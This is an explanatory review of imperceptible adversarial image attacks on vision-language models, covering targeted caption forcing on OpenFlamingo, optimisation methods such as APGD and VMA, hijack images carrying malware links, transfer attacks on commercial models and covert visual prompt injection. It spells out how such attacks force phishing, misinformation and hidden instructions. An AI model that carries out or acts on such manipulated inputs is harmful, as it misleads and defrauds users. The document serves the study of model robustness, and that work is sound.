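# Imperceptible adversarial attacks on the captions and answers of vision-language models

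## What is an imperceptible attack on an image caption?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text, such as a caption describing a photograph. An imperceptible attack on the caption is a change to the picture, too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model write something else. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, printed pairs of photographs that look the same to a person. The model captions the first photograph correctly, but for the second it writes text that the attacker chose beforehand, such as a pointer to a website or a false news item. Each colour value in the second photograph differs from the first by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

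The attacker's text can be unrelated to the picture. In a follow-up paper, *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked a second model, LLaVA, with changes of up to 4/255. LLaVA then captioned a picture of a train on the tracks with advice to sell stocks because the markets were crashing, and a picture of two horses in the snow with "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore questions."

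These attacks are targeted, meaning that the attacker aims for a particular output, whereas an untargeted attack aims only to make the output wrong. Targeted attacks can force text or shift perception, and the difference determines what an attacker can do with the result. A text-forcing attack adjusts the image until the model writes a given string, which an attacker needs to deliver a working link. A perception-shifting attack makes the model process one image as if it were another (for example, a dog as if it were a car) and leaves the wording to the model. Schlarmann and Hein demonstrate a text-forcing attack.

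### From pixels to a sentence

The model they attacked was OpenFlamingo 9B, which has nine billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *OpenFlamingo*, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) built it as an open reproduction of DeepMind's Flamingo model by joining two ready-made parts. The first, CLIP ViT-L/14, is a widely used vision encoder, a model that turns pixels into numerical features. It was trained on captioned images to give a picture and a matching description similar features. It cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each. The second part, MPT-7B, is a language model with seven billion parameters that handles only text.

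Gao and colleagues left both parts frozen and trained little besides the connection between them. A small network called a Perceiver resampler condenses the patch features, and cross-attention modules at every fourth layer of the language model let the text draw on the condensed features. In cross-attention, each position in the text produces a query, and each image feature produces a key and a value. The text position takes in a mixture of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. The language model receives all its information about the picture through this channel, so whoever controls the features controls that information.

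The caption comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For an image x and a text y of L tokens, the model assigns the probability

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x).

Each token depends on the image and on all the tokens before it. One unlikely token can therefore keep the model from producing the target string, so the perturbed image must make each target token probable in turn.

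A user tells OpenFlamingo what to do by giving it examples. In four-shot prompting, the prompt contains four context images, each followed by the word "Output:" and a caption, and then the query image followed by "Output:" and a blank. Zero-shot prompting uses no context images, but Gao and colleagues still include two example captions without their images to show the model the format. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human captions, four captioned context images raised OpenFlamingo 9B's score from 79.5 to 89.0 in CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches human ones.

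Context images also give an attacker more images to alter. Schlarmann and Hein tested an attacker who can alter only the query image and one who can alter the context images too. The first is more realistic for a picture found on the web, because whoever sets up the captioning service would normally choose the context images.

### One step in 255

An ordinary digital photograph stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The perturbation, written δ, is the set of small changes that the attacker adds to these numbers. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any single number may change, as a fraction of the full range. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change in δ.

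With a budget of 1/255, a pixel value of 128 can end up anywhere from 127 to 129. With 4/255, it can range from 124 to 132. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), which tested how visible such changes are, started its scale at 1/255 because displays round away anything smaller.

Even a limit of one step per value leaves the attacker many options, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the attacker may adjust all of them together. Nearly every value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, so the number of permitted versions of one photograph has more than 71,000 digits.

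An attacker who has the model's weights can compute a gradient instead of searching at random. The gradient gives, for every value at once, the direction of change that makes the target text more probable. Suppose that one step in one value moves some internal feature by only 0.0001. If all 150,528 values move one step in the directions that push the feature the same way, the effects add up to about 15. Effects don't add this exactly in real networks, but the arithmetic shows why a cap on the change to each value is a weak limit on the total effect.

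### What the word "imperceptible" rests on

Whether a perturbation is imperceptible depends on what people can see. Schlarmann and Hein call their perturbations hardly visible and support this with example images, but they report no test with human viewers. A year later, Schlarmann and colleagues described perturbations of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and accepted that a user paying close attention could notice perturbations of 4/255.

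Other researchers have tested viewers on images made for other attacks. The closest match is a study of 330 people in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025). Each participant judged 50 images of 224 by 224 pixels. These were ten bird photographs, each shown untouched and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw an example of a heavy perturbation and a faint one, but they still almost always missed the smallest changes. They caught most of the images at 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255. Detection would be harder in practice, because nobody warns users about an attack or shows them what to look for.

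In an earlier experiment, people detected perturbations much less often. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed people an original image and its perturbed copy for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between, and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "different" for 7% of pairs at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs, so the 2/255 figure is barely above the false-alarm rate.

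At 4/255, participants in one study detected most of the attacked images, while those in the other detected about one in nine. The task probably explains much of this gap, since people are less likely to notice noise in a one-second glance than when they inspect an image expecting to find it. The two teams also attacked different image classifiers. Results from side-by-side viewing are consistent with those from the one-second glances. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, 36 people graded 31 image pairs on a scale where 1 meant no visible difference, 2 a visible but not annoying one and 3 an annoying one. Average grades stayed below 2 for every budget from 1/255 to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255.

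The budget is a crude guide to what people notice. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports two tests with images made to attack vision-language models. In the first, participants who were told to look for perturbations flagged 27.4% of the attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, far fewer than Redgrave and Czajka's participants caught at 8/255. In the second, ten people looked at 40 images, all perturbed at 16/255 by one of four methods, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of one method's images and only about 30% of the images from each of two others. Because everyone had to choose exactly half, these percentages only rank the methods, but they show that the same budget can produce changes of very different visibility.

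*RAID* (2025), a dataset of attacked images, reports structural similarity, a computed score that is 1 for identical images. Its images average 0.85 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255. The paper does not call even the 8/255 images imperceptible, because a distance between images does not establish what a person can see.

None of these studies showed viewers the OpenFlamingo images. Still, the claim of imperceptibility looks sound at 1/255, the smallest change the file format allows, which forewarned viewers nearly always missed. "Imperceptible" is too strong at 4/255, where the attack on OpenFlamingo works far more reliably. A person glancing at such a picture will probably notice nothing, but someone who suspects an attack may well find the noise.

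### Who attacks whom

How much visibility matters depends on who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who has no reason to hide the perturbation because no one else is looking at the image. Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, studied users who craft an image to make a model produce abusive or otherwise harmful text that its training normally suppresses. They found this much easier with images than with text, where the optimisation methods of the time often failed.

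Schlarmann and Hein consider a third party who prepares the picture and an honest user who gives it to the model. The user is the victim and may mistake the output for the model's own description of the picture and act on it, for instance by following a link. Here the perturbation has to go unnoticed, or the user may distrust the picture before the model processes it.

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, assume the same parties. They add that cutting a model off from the internet does not protect it, because the user supplies the picture, perhaps from an email or a job applicant's CV. The attacker cannot see the conversation and does not know what the user will ask, so they prepare the image to work with a set of likely questions.

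Both teams assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Attackers have this access to any model whose developer publishes the weights, as OpenFlamingo's did. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that security breaches may also give attackers white-box access to some closed models. An attacker with black-box access can at most send the model queries and read the answers. Such attackers usually rely on transfer, making the image against an open model and hoping that it also works on the closed one. A white-box result alone therefore shows a danger to users of the attacked model, but not how far that danger extends to the commercial services that most people use.

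### Earlier captioning attacks

The idea of dictating a caption predates today's vision-language models. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioner that combines an image-recognition network with a recurrent network, an older design that generates text word by word. They gave each of 1,000 COCO images a target caption and counted a success only when the network produced exactly that caption. They succeeded for 95.8% of the images, and each run took about 38 seconds on one graphics card. The network captioned one altered picture of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." They penalised the total squared change to the image rather than capping the change to each colour value, so their perturbations have no fixed limit per colour value to compare with 1/255.

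The paper describes itself as the first on captioning, but *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) appeared about three months earlier. That paper attacked a model that captions separate regions of a picture. In one example, the model located the plates on a table correctly but labelled them all "a window on a building".

Chen and colleagues' success rate needs careful interpretation because of how they chose their targets. They used only captions that Show-and-Tell had already produced for other photographs, reasoning that the network could only write captions like those it had learned from. This excluded targets such as a link or a stock tip. Since each target was an ordinary caption of another picture, an exact match does not show whether the attack merely forced a string or made the network process, for example, a stop sign as a teddy bear.

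Their transfer tests give some idea of how much the difference matters. They counted a transfer as successful if a second captioner produced a similar sentence, even if it wasn't identical. For example, an image that made Show-and-Tell write "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" made the other captioner write "A man on a surfboard in the air," which conveys the meaning in different words.

With OpenFlamingo and its contemporaries, attackers were no longer limited in what text they could target. The models' language components had been trained on text of every kind, so they could produce a web address or an insult. Several groups exploited this in 2023, and they allowed larger changes to the image than Schlarmann and Hein did. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used limits of 16/255 and more for their jailbreaks because they wanted a single image that would work with many different requests.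 Carlini and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change.

The most closely related work is by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who made two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, return text the attacker chose, including a phishing message. They also planted instructions that steered the rest of the conversation, such as one to talk like a pirate, while the model still answered questions about the picture correctly. They presented these attacks as proofs of concept, did not limit the size of the perturbation, and left making it imperceptible to future work. Schlarmann and Hein, working at the same time, limited the perturbation to 1/255 or 4/255.

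## How did Schlarmann and Hein control OpenFlamingo's captions, and how often did it work?

Schlarmann and Hein expressed the attacker's aim in terms of the negative log-likelihood of a text. This is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, with the sign reversed. It is zero if the model is certain to write the text, and it grows as the text becomes less likely.

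The targeted attack looks for the perturbation that makes this number as small as possible for the attacker's text ŷ:

minimise over δ_q, δ_c: −Σ log p(ŷ_l | ŷ_{<l}, z, q + δ_q, c + δ_c)

The untargeted attack uses the true caption y and makes the number as large as possible:

maximise over δ_q, δ_c: −Σ log p(y_l | y_{<l}, z, q + δ_q, c + δ_c)

Here q is the query image, c the context images and z the text of the prompt. The sum runs over all tokens of the caption, and ŷ_{<l} means the target tokens before token l. The perturbations must satisfy ‖δ_q‖∞ ≤ ε_q and ‖δ_c‖∞ ≤ ε_c. If ε_c is zero, the attacker can alter only the query image.

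During the optimisation, the model receives the earlier target tokens as though it had already written them, so a single pass gives the probabilities of all the target tokens. (The printed equation has the true caption's tokens there, apparently by mistake.) When a user asks for a caption, the model continues from its own output, so one wrong token near the start can make the rest of the caption wrong too.

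Suppose the target has three tokens, and the clean image gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. The loss is 4.61 + 1.61 + 0.69 = 6.91. If the attack raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the loss drops to 0.18, and the probability of the whole string rises from 0.1% to about 84%. Adding 0.01 to the first token's original probability would cut the loss by 0.69, but adding 0.01 to the third's would cut it by only 0.02, so the optimisation mainly raises the probability of the least likely token. Once the total loss is below 0.69, the whole string has a probability above 50%, and so does each token in it. A model that always picks the most likely next token will then write the string exactly.

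### Searching for the perturbation

The standard method for such problems is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original image, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and moves each value by a fixed step in the direction that improves the loss. It then resets any value that has changed by more than the budget allows to the nearest permitted value, a step called projection. PGD repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times.

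Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few iterations at a mediocre result, which makes the attacked model look more robust than it is. Their automatic variant, APGD, adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with large steps to explore the permitted images widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last checkpoint improved the objective, or if neither the best result nor the step size has changed since then. Each update also carries over part of the previous movement, a technique called momentum.

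The user of APGD chooses only the number of iterations. APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 image classifiers when all of them optimised the usual log-likelihood loss. For OpenFlamingo, Schlarmann and Hein changed only the starting step, cutting it from twice the budget to the budget itself because the attack worked better that way.

### Forcing a chosen sentence

For the main targeted test, Schlarmann and Hein ran 500 iterations per attack on COCO photographs. They tried two target strings and counted an attack as successful only if the model's output contained the exact string. The table gives the success rates.

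| Target text | Budget | No context images | Four context images, only the query attacked | Four context images, all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 1/255 | 51.66% | 53.20% | 86.00% |
| "Please reset your password" | 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 1/255 | 4.00% | 4.3% | 23.20% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4/255 | 83.80% | 89.3% | 100% |

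At 4/255, the attack nearly always produces the attacker's text. At 1/255, where the changes are most plausibly imperceptible, it produces the password message for about half of the photographs and the vaccination sentence for one in 25. The vaccination sentence has eight words and the password message has four, and each extra token is another chance for the output to go wrong.

When only the query image was attacked, including four clean, correctly captioned images in the prompt did not protect the model, and the success rates were slightly higher than with no examples. Altering the context images as well made the attack much more successful at 1/255, but the query-only rates are closer to what a stranger could achieve by supplying a single image.

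Schlarmann and Hein also report BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap in words and phrases between the output and the target. For the password message at 1/255 without context images, the score is 51.51, almost the same as the success rate, which suggests that the failed outputs contained hardly any of the target's words. For the vaccination sentence, the score is 10.04 and the success rate is 4%, so some of the failed outputs probably contained fragments of the sentence.

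Even a 4% success rate can be enough for an attacker, who chooses the picture. Someone who wants to spread the vaccination sentence can run the attack on 50 photographs and publish one that works. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 87%.

### The effect of more computation

Schlarmann and Hein could run at most 500 iterations of their attack for their main tables. To test the effect of this limit, they attacked 100 COCO photographs at 1/255, without context images, for different numbers of iterations.

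| Iterations | Targeted success rate | CIDEr after untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 73.88 |
| 10 | 0% | 38.57 |
| 100 | 12% | 19.39 |
| 500 | 56% | 15.72 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 11.31 |
| 5,000 | 83% | 7.49 |

With ten iterations, the untargeted attack ruins OpenFlamingo's captions, but the targeted attack never succeeds. The targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular string, while the untargeted attack can produce any of many wrong captions.

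The targeted success rate was still rising at 5,000 iterations. With 100 photographs, each percentage has a margin of several points, but the rise from 56% to 83% is too large to be noise. A failure after 500 iterations therefore doesn't show that no suitable image exists. Every success rate in the main table is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve with more iterations and the same limit on changes to the image.

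APGD's checkpoints also depend on the planned length of the run, so a longer run explores for much longer before it settles. The first chance to halve the step size comes at iteration 110 in a run of 500 iterations and at iteration 1,100 in a run of 5,000. Croce and Hein observed the same pattern on classifiers, where runs with more iterations improved more slowly at first but ended with better results.

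A fraudster may need only one image, and can run the attack on it for far longer than someone who needs hundreds of attacks to estimate a model's success rate under attack. Schlarmann and Hein used 5,000 iterations for their printed examples of false news, and Schlarmann and colleagues later used 10,000 against LLaVA. Longer runs also made the attack more effective for the vaccination sentence at 1/255. Schlarmann and Hein give no success rate for those runs, so the 4% in the main table is the figure most likely to understate the danger.

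### Making the caption wrong

For the untargeted attack, Schlarmann and Hein took 1,000 examples from each of four datasets and again ran 500 iterations. Without context images, the CIDEr score on COCO fell from 84.01 to 9.59 at 1/255 and to 1.69 at 4/255. For comparison, they shuffled 1,000 human captions among the photographs, and these mismatched captions scored 3.01 on average over 100 shuffles. The model's captions at 4/255 therefore scored lower than human captions of other pictures. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, the score fell from 59.57 to 7.45 at 1/255 and to 1.17 at 4/255.

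The attack also makes OpenFlamingo worse at answering questions about images. OK-VQA contains questions about pictures that require outside knowledge, and VizWiz contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. OpenFlamingo's accuracy on OK-VQA fell from 34.72% to 1.92% at 1/255 and 1.14% at 4/255. On VizWiz it fell from 17.94% to 3.05% and 2.06%. The attack removed most of the model's ability at both tasks, but the model was already weak at them, particularly VizWiz, so these results don't show that the attack would work on a model that answers questions well.

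Four context images raised the clean scores on three of the four datasets but gave little protection against the attack. On COCO the clean score rose to 94.56, but attacking the query image alone at 1/255 reduced the score to 11.30.

At 1/255, many of the captions fluently describe a scene that isn't there, which the scores don't show. A herd of grazing horses became "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket," and a plate of Japanese food became "Serena Williams and her husband, Alexis Ohanian, at the inauguration." At 4/255, some of the output broke down, and for one picture of giraffes the model repeated "spider web" over and over. The attack only pushed the model away from the correct caption, so nobody chose the giraffe or the inauguration, even though the fluent captions look like the work of a perception-shifting attack.

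Schlarmann and Hein also checked how much of the perturbation the attack needs by keeping the largest 60% of the pixel changes in each image and setting the rest to zero. The COCO score after the untargeted attack was 24.99 at 1/255 and 3.65 at 4/255, still far below the 84.01 on clean images. The attack that produces the password message also still worked well at 4/255, but at 1/255 it needed more of the pixel changes.

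### Limits of the 2023 experiments

Saving an attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file could weaken the attack, because the optimiser may change a pixel value by a fraction of a step, such as 0.4, which rounding removes. Schlarmann and Hein report no test of this rounding or of the recompression that many websites apply to uploads. Deleting the smallest changes, which resembles part of what rounding does, hurt the targeted attack most at 1/255. The least visible version of the attack may therefore also be the most fragile, although rounding also increases some changes, and an attacker who expects it could include it in the optimisation.

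Schlarmann and Hein's experiments cover one family of models, OpenFlamingo. They had earlier attacked a version with a different language component, LLaMA, and mention that it was similarly vulnerable. They always had white-box access. The prompt was fixed for each task ("Output:" for captions, "Short Answer:" for questions), so the attacker knew what text would accompany the picture. The main table uses only two target strings, whose success rates at 1/255 differ by a factor of 13. Two strings are too few to predict how often the attack would succeed with a web address or a 30-word news item.

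### The same idea on four other models

Two years later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of models and targets in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*. They used their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA) on four open models (LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL), testing every combination of five prompts, ten images and ten target texts, for a total of 500 attacks per model. One target was "Attention! You vision language model could be maliciously manipulated." Success rates ranged from 78% to 100% depending on the model and the prompt, and averaged about 91%.

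Schlarmann and Hein controlled every token of OpenFlamingo's output with an imperceptible perturbation before VMA did, although the VMA paper describes VMA as the first attack to do this. VMA adds evidence that the weakness isn't limited to OpenFlamingo or to a couple of convenient strings.

Wang and colleagues list perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, but their table of success rates for chosen texts does not show which one they used. Even the smallest is four times the budget at which Schlarmann and Hein got the password message about half the time, and 16/255 is hard to call imperceptible. Results for related tasks, where they do state the budget, suggest that 4/255 can be very effective. With it, they made the models refuse to answer harmless questions in 88% to 97% of cases, and deny that an object in the picture was there in at least 98.97%. However, both are easier to obtain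 than one exact sentence, because a refusal or a denial can take many forms.

The criterion for success is also less clear than in the 2023 paper. Wang and colleagues write that string matching suits this task, but they also include the instructions they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for judging whether the target text had manipulated the response. Under those instructions, GPT-4o could accept an output that an exact match would reject. The success rates for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are also identical on four of the five prompts, which would be a strange coincidence and may be a copying error. The broad finding doesn't depend on those rates, since the attack also succeeded 83% to 100% of the time on LLaVA and 85% to 91% on Qwen2-VL.

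Wang and colleagues first tried plain PGD but abandoned it because it failed to force exact outputs from LLaVA. They blame this partly on the probability of a whole sentence being a long chain of conditional probabilities, which gives the search many poor solutions to get stuck in. They also blame the projection, which interrupts the search whenever it pulls a pixel value back within the allowed range.

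VMA deals with the first problem by using Adam, an optimiser common in the training of neural networks. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and uses them to smooth the direction and adapt the size of each step. For the second problem, VMA replaces each pixel value with a formula that cannot leave the budget:

pixel value = lower limit + σ(z) × (upper limit − lower limit)

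The function σ turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel value of 128 becomes 124 + 8σ(z), which stays between 124 and 132 for any z. The optimiser can therefore change z freely, without a projection step to keep the pixel within the budget.

On Phi-3, Wang and colleagues tested the formula and Adam's momentum separately. Without either, the attack succeeded 71% of the time and took 104 iterations on average. The formula alone raised the success rate to 79%, and momentum alone raised it to 88%. Together they raised it to 96% and cut the average to 26 iterations. So plain descent does not fail on every model, and its failure on LLaVA may be partly due to its settings, since Schlarmann and colleagues had forced LLaVA to produce whole sentences the year before.

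When Wang and colleagues varied only VMA's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, the attack's success rate on Phi-3 went from 10% at the lowest value to 91% at the highest. Testing only the lowest value would have made Phi-3 look fairly safe. The short runs on OpenFlamingo were misleading in the same way, because a weak attack can easily make a vulnerable model look robust.

Wang and colleagues found that longer targets remain harder for VMA and that images made for one model transfer poorly to others. They also optimized each image for a known prompt. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) compares VMA and PGD with a newer method designed to work across many questions. It confirms that all three transfer poorly between models and reports that VMA and PGD become much less effective when the user asks a different question.

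## Could such images defraud or mislead real users?

Schlarmann and Hein describe several ways a manipulated caption could harm an innocent user. It could point to a malicious website, repeat a false claim about health or invent alarming political news. If a news organisation let a model write articles from pictures, the attacker's story could reach a large audience. A blind person who uses a model to understand their surroundings could get a false description.

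These scenarios depend on four assumptions: the attacker can reach the model that the victim uses, the image works whatever the user asks, the perturbation survives resizing and compression, and the user believes the output and acts on it. The 2023 experiments do not establish any of them. Schlarmann and Hein had the model's weights, knew the prompt in advance, and report no test of compression or of users' reactions.

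### When the attacker doesn't know the question

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) dealt with not knowing what a user would ask by optimising one image over many instructions at once. Using a general collection of 52,000 instructions, they adjusted the image so that a version of LLaVA would answer all of them with "Download the guide at malware.com for an interactive tour!" They then tested the image on 1,000 instructions they had held back, and counted only exact matches as successes because a garbled address is useless to a fraudster.

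They also tried to plant the false claim that the Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome. They optimised the image until the model responded as it would if its prompt had contained the claim, then asked 20 questions whose answers depend on the tower's location, such as which landmarks are near it.

| Budget | Exact malware message | Answers that put the tower in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
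| 4/255 | 94% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 40% |

At 4/255, one image can deliver a working link to almost anyone who uses this model. Bailey and colleagues rounded the pixel values to whole numbers before testing, so the result holds for an ordinary image file. The attack never worked below 4/255, whereas Schlarmann and Hein forced their password message about half the time at 1/255 with a known prompt. The models and target strings differ, and a stronger optimiser might succeed below 4/255, but the results suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the question needs a larger perturbation, which is easier to see.

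The message is also the same for every question, so someone who asks what breed a dog is and gets an advertisement for a tour may well become suspicious. Answers that fit each question while reflecting the same false claim would be more convincing, but the table shows that they were harder to produce. At 8/255, the model gave the false answer to one question in 20.

A perception-shifting attack avoids the problem because it changes what the model processes before it receives any question. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-VL, a recent open model. The model's vision encoder passes a sequence of visual tokens to its language component, each tied to a fixed region of the picture. The attack changes the source image until each token resembles the one at the same position in a target image.

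The test used 469 pairs of photographs. An attack succeeded only if the model, in separate conversations, named the target object as the main one, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there. Token matching succeeded for 38.2% of pairs at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255, while text forcing plateaued near 24% over the same range. Text forcing did well on the question used in the optimisation, but the model often still confirmed that the original object was present, because nothing in the text-forcing objective removes it.

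This comparison puts text forcing at a disadvantage, because Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar optimised it for one question and a one-word answer such as "dog", whereas Bailey and colleagues optimised over thousands of instructions. A fraudster who wants the model to deliver a link also doesn't need it to deny that there is a dog in the picture. The result matters more for false news, where the model has to keep to the story when users ask follow-up questions.

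Token matching needs a fairly large perturbation budget too. It succeeded on 8.7% of pairs at 2/255 and on almost none at 1/255. Attacks that miss the full criterion can still mislead, since at 2/255 the model confirmed that the target object was present in 35% of pairs. Even a successful attack can leave traces of the original image. In one example at 4/255, the model described the cat from the target image lying on the sunlit steps from the original.

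### Reaching closed models

Both of these attacks require white-box access, which closed models don't offer. Images that force a model to output specific text have also transferred poorly to other models. Bailey and colleagues tested images made for LLaVA on another open model, BLIP-2, and images made for BLIP-2 on LLaVA, and the malware message never appeared. They then optimised one image against both LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP. It worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. An attacker using this method would have to target services built on an open model they can download.

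Attacks that shift what a model perceives transfer much better. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) made images against public CLIP models and tested them on closed models, whose weights and design they didn't know. They matched each image's features to those of a chosen picture or phrase, usually with a budget of 8/255. The change apparently carries over because CLIP and the closed models represent pictures in similar ways. They call it "authority laundering" when the model answers honestly about the wrong content and the user takes the answer as an expert opinion on the picture they can see.

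To test misinformation, the ETH team altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the September 11 attacks, to move their features towards the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times per photograph whether the event was real. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake every time, Grok 4.2 97.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 37.5%. These rates are imprecise because they come from only eight photographs.

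Eliciting false health advice required a much larger change to the image, because the models read the printing on the box. Roaccutane is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. With a budget of 32/255, the team made a photograph of its packaging resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then called the drug safe in pregnancy in all five attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it and gave a warning. In another example, Grok endorsed eating a death cap mushroom after the attack made its image resemble an edible oyster mushroom.

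Identity was harder to control. The researchers tried to make portraits of ten public figures each pass for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. Grok 4.2 named the intended person in 54.4% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.2%. Hiding an identity was far easier than assigning a new one, as the four models tested failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were left out because they decline to identify people in photographs. That safeguard was unreliable. When the researchers altered a screenshot of a news report on a South Korean actor's death, both models identified the person in it as Elon Musk in every attempt, although the article named the actor.

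The shopping cases come closest to ordinary fraud. When asked to choose between a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, every model recommended the Casio. After the researchers altered the cheap watch's image to resemble a Rolex to the models, every model recommended the cheap watch. They also sabotaged a competitor's product by making an Apple Watch resemble a toy made of candy, using a perturbation of only 4/255, and most models switched to a Samsung watch. The researchers also tested ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act for its user, by replacing one picture in a screenshot of Amazon search results with a doctored picture of a candy watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors.

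The ETH researchers chose the images for these cases by hand. A real attacker could do the same and test each image privately before posting it.

Newer models remain vulnerable at larger budgets. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested several in August, using 1,000 image pairs and a budget of 16/255, and published the results in October in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Each model captioned both the attacked image and the target image, and the attack succeeded if GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two captions at 0.5 or more out of 1. This criterion is looser than the one used on Qwen3-VL, because a caption can pass while still mentioning things from the original picture. The success rate was 56% to 61% on three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

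Extra reasoning did little to help earlier models. With the same budget and nearly the same criterion, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 44.5% of images against GPT-5.4 and 46.1% with its reasoning mode on. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 76.8% without reasoning and 74.0% with it. Reasoning can't easily correct the error if the model's only evidence about the picture is already wrong.

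None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are among today's leading models. The results on their predecessors make it unlikely that these models are immune, but don't show how often attacks on them would succeed.

### What a shifted perception cannot produce

These attacks on commercial models differ from the 2023 attack in two ways. First, their perturbation budgets are 4 to 32 times as large. At 4/255, the ETH team's attempts to assign a chosen identity almost always failed, and the team concedes that an attentive user could notice the changes to some of its images. Second, none of these attacks lets the attacker choose the model's exact words.

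To find the most such an attack can achieve, the ETH team imagines a "perception oracle", an attacker who can make the model process any picture while the user sees a different one. The model still answers honestly and keeps its other knowledge. If a user asks a model with access to current news "who died today?", no picture will make it falsely answer that Elon Musk did. Likewise, in the 2023 examples, no photograph of another scene would lead an honest model to tell its user to reset a password.

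An attacker who also writes the question can get around part of this limit. The ETH researchers showed Grok a headline saying that a billionaire had died, altered so that the model processed it as a portrait of Musk, and asked "who is it?" Grok named Musk. It didn't say that anyone had died, but a person who read the headline and the answer together would conclude that Musk had. On a social network, the attacker can post the picture, the question and the model's reply for others to read. In a private conversation, the victim chooses the question, so the attacker can't use this trick.

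### Hidden instructions

An attacker can also put words in an image to make a model output chosen text. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, hid a faint written instruction in each image and added a perturbation that made closed models more likely to pick it up, keeping both changes within 16/255. In the captioning test, the attacker wanted the model to output a sentence such as "Search ICML website" (ICML is a machine-learning conference). The reported success rates are 53% for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 2.5 and 7% for Claude 4.5.

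Ding and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the model outputs the exact sentence, but they counted a success whenever an AI judge scored the output's similarity to the target above 0.3. Scores averaged 0.249 for GPT-5 and 0.348 for Gemini 2.5 over all images. Even if every failure scored zero, the successes averaged at most about 0.47 and 0.43. Many outputs must therefore have differed considerably from the intended sentence, which matters if the sentence contains a web address, because one wrong character would stop the address from working.

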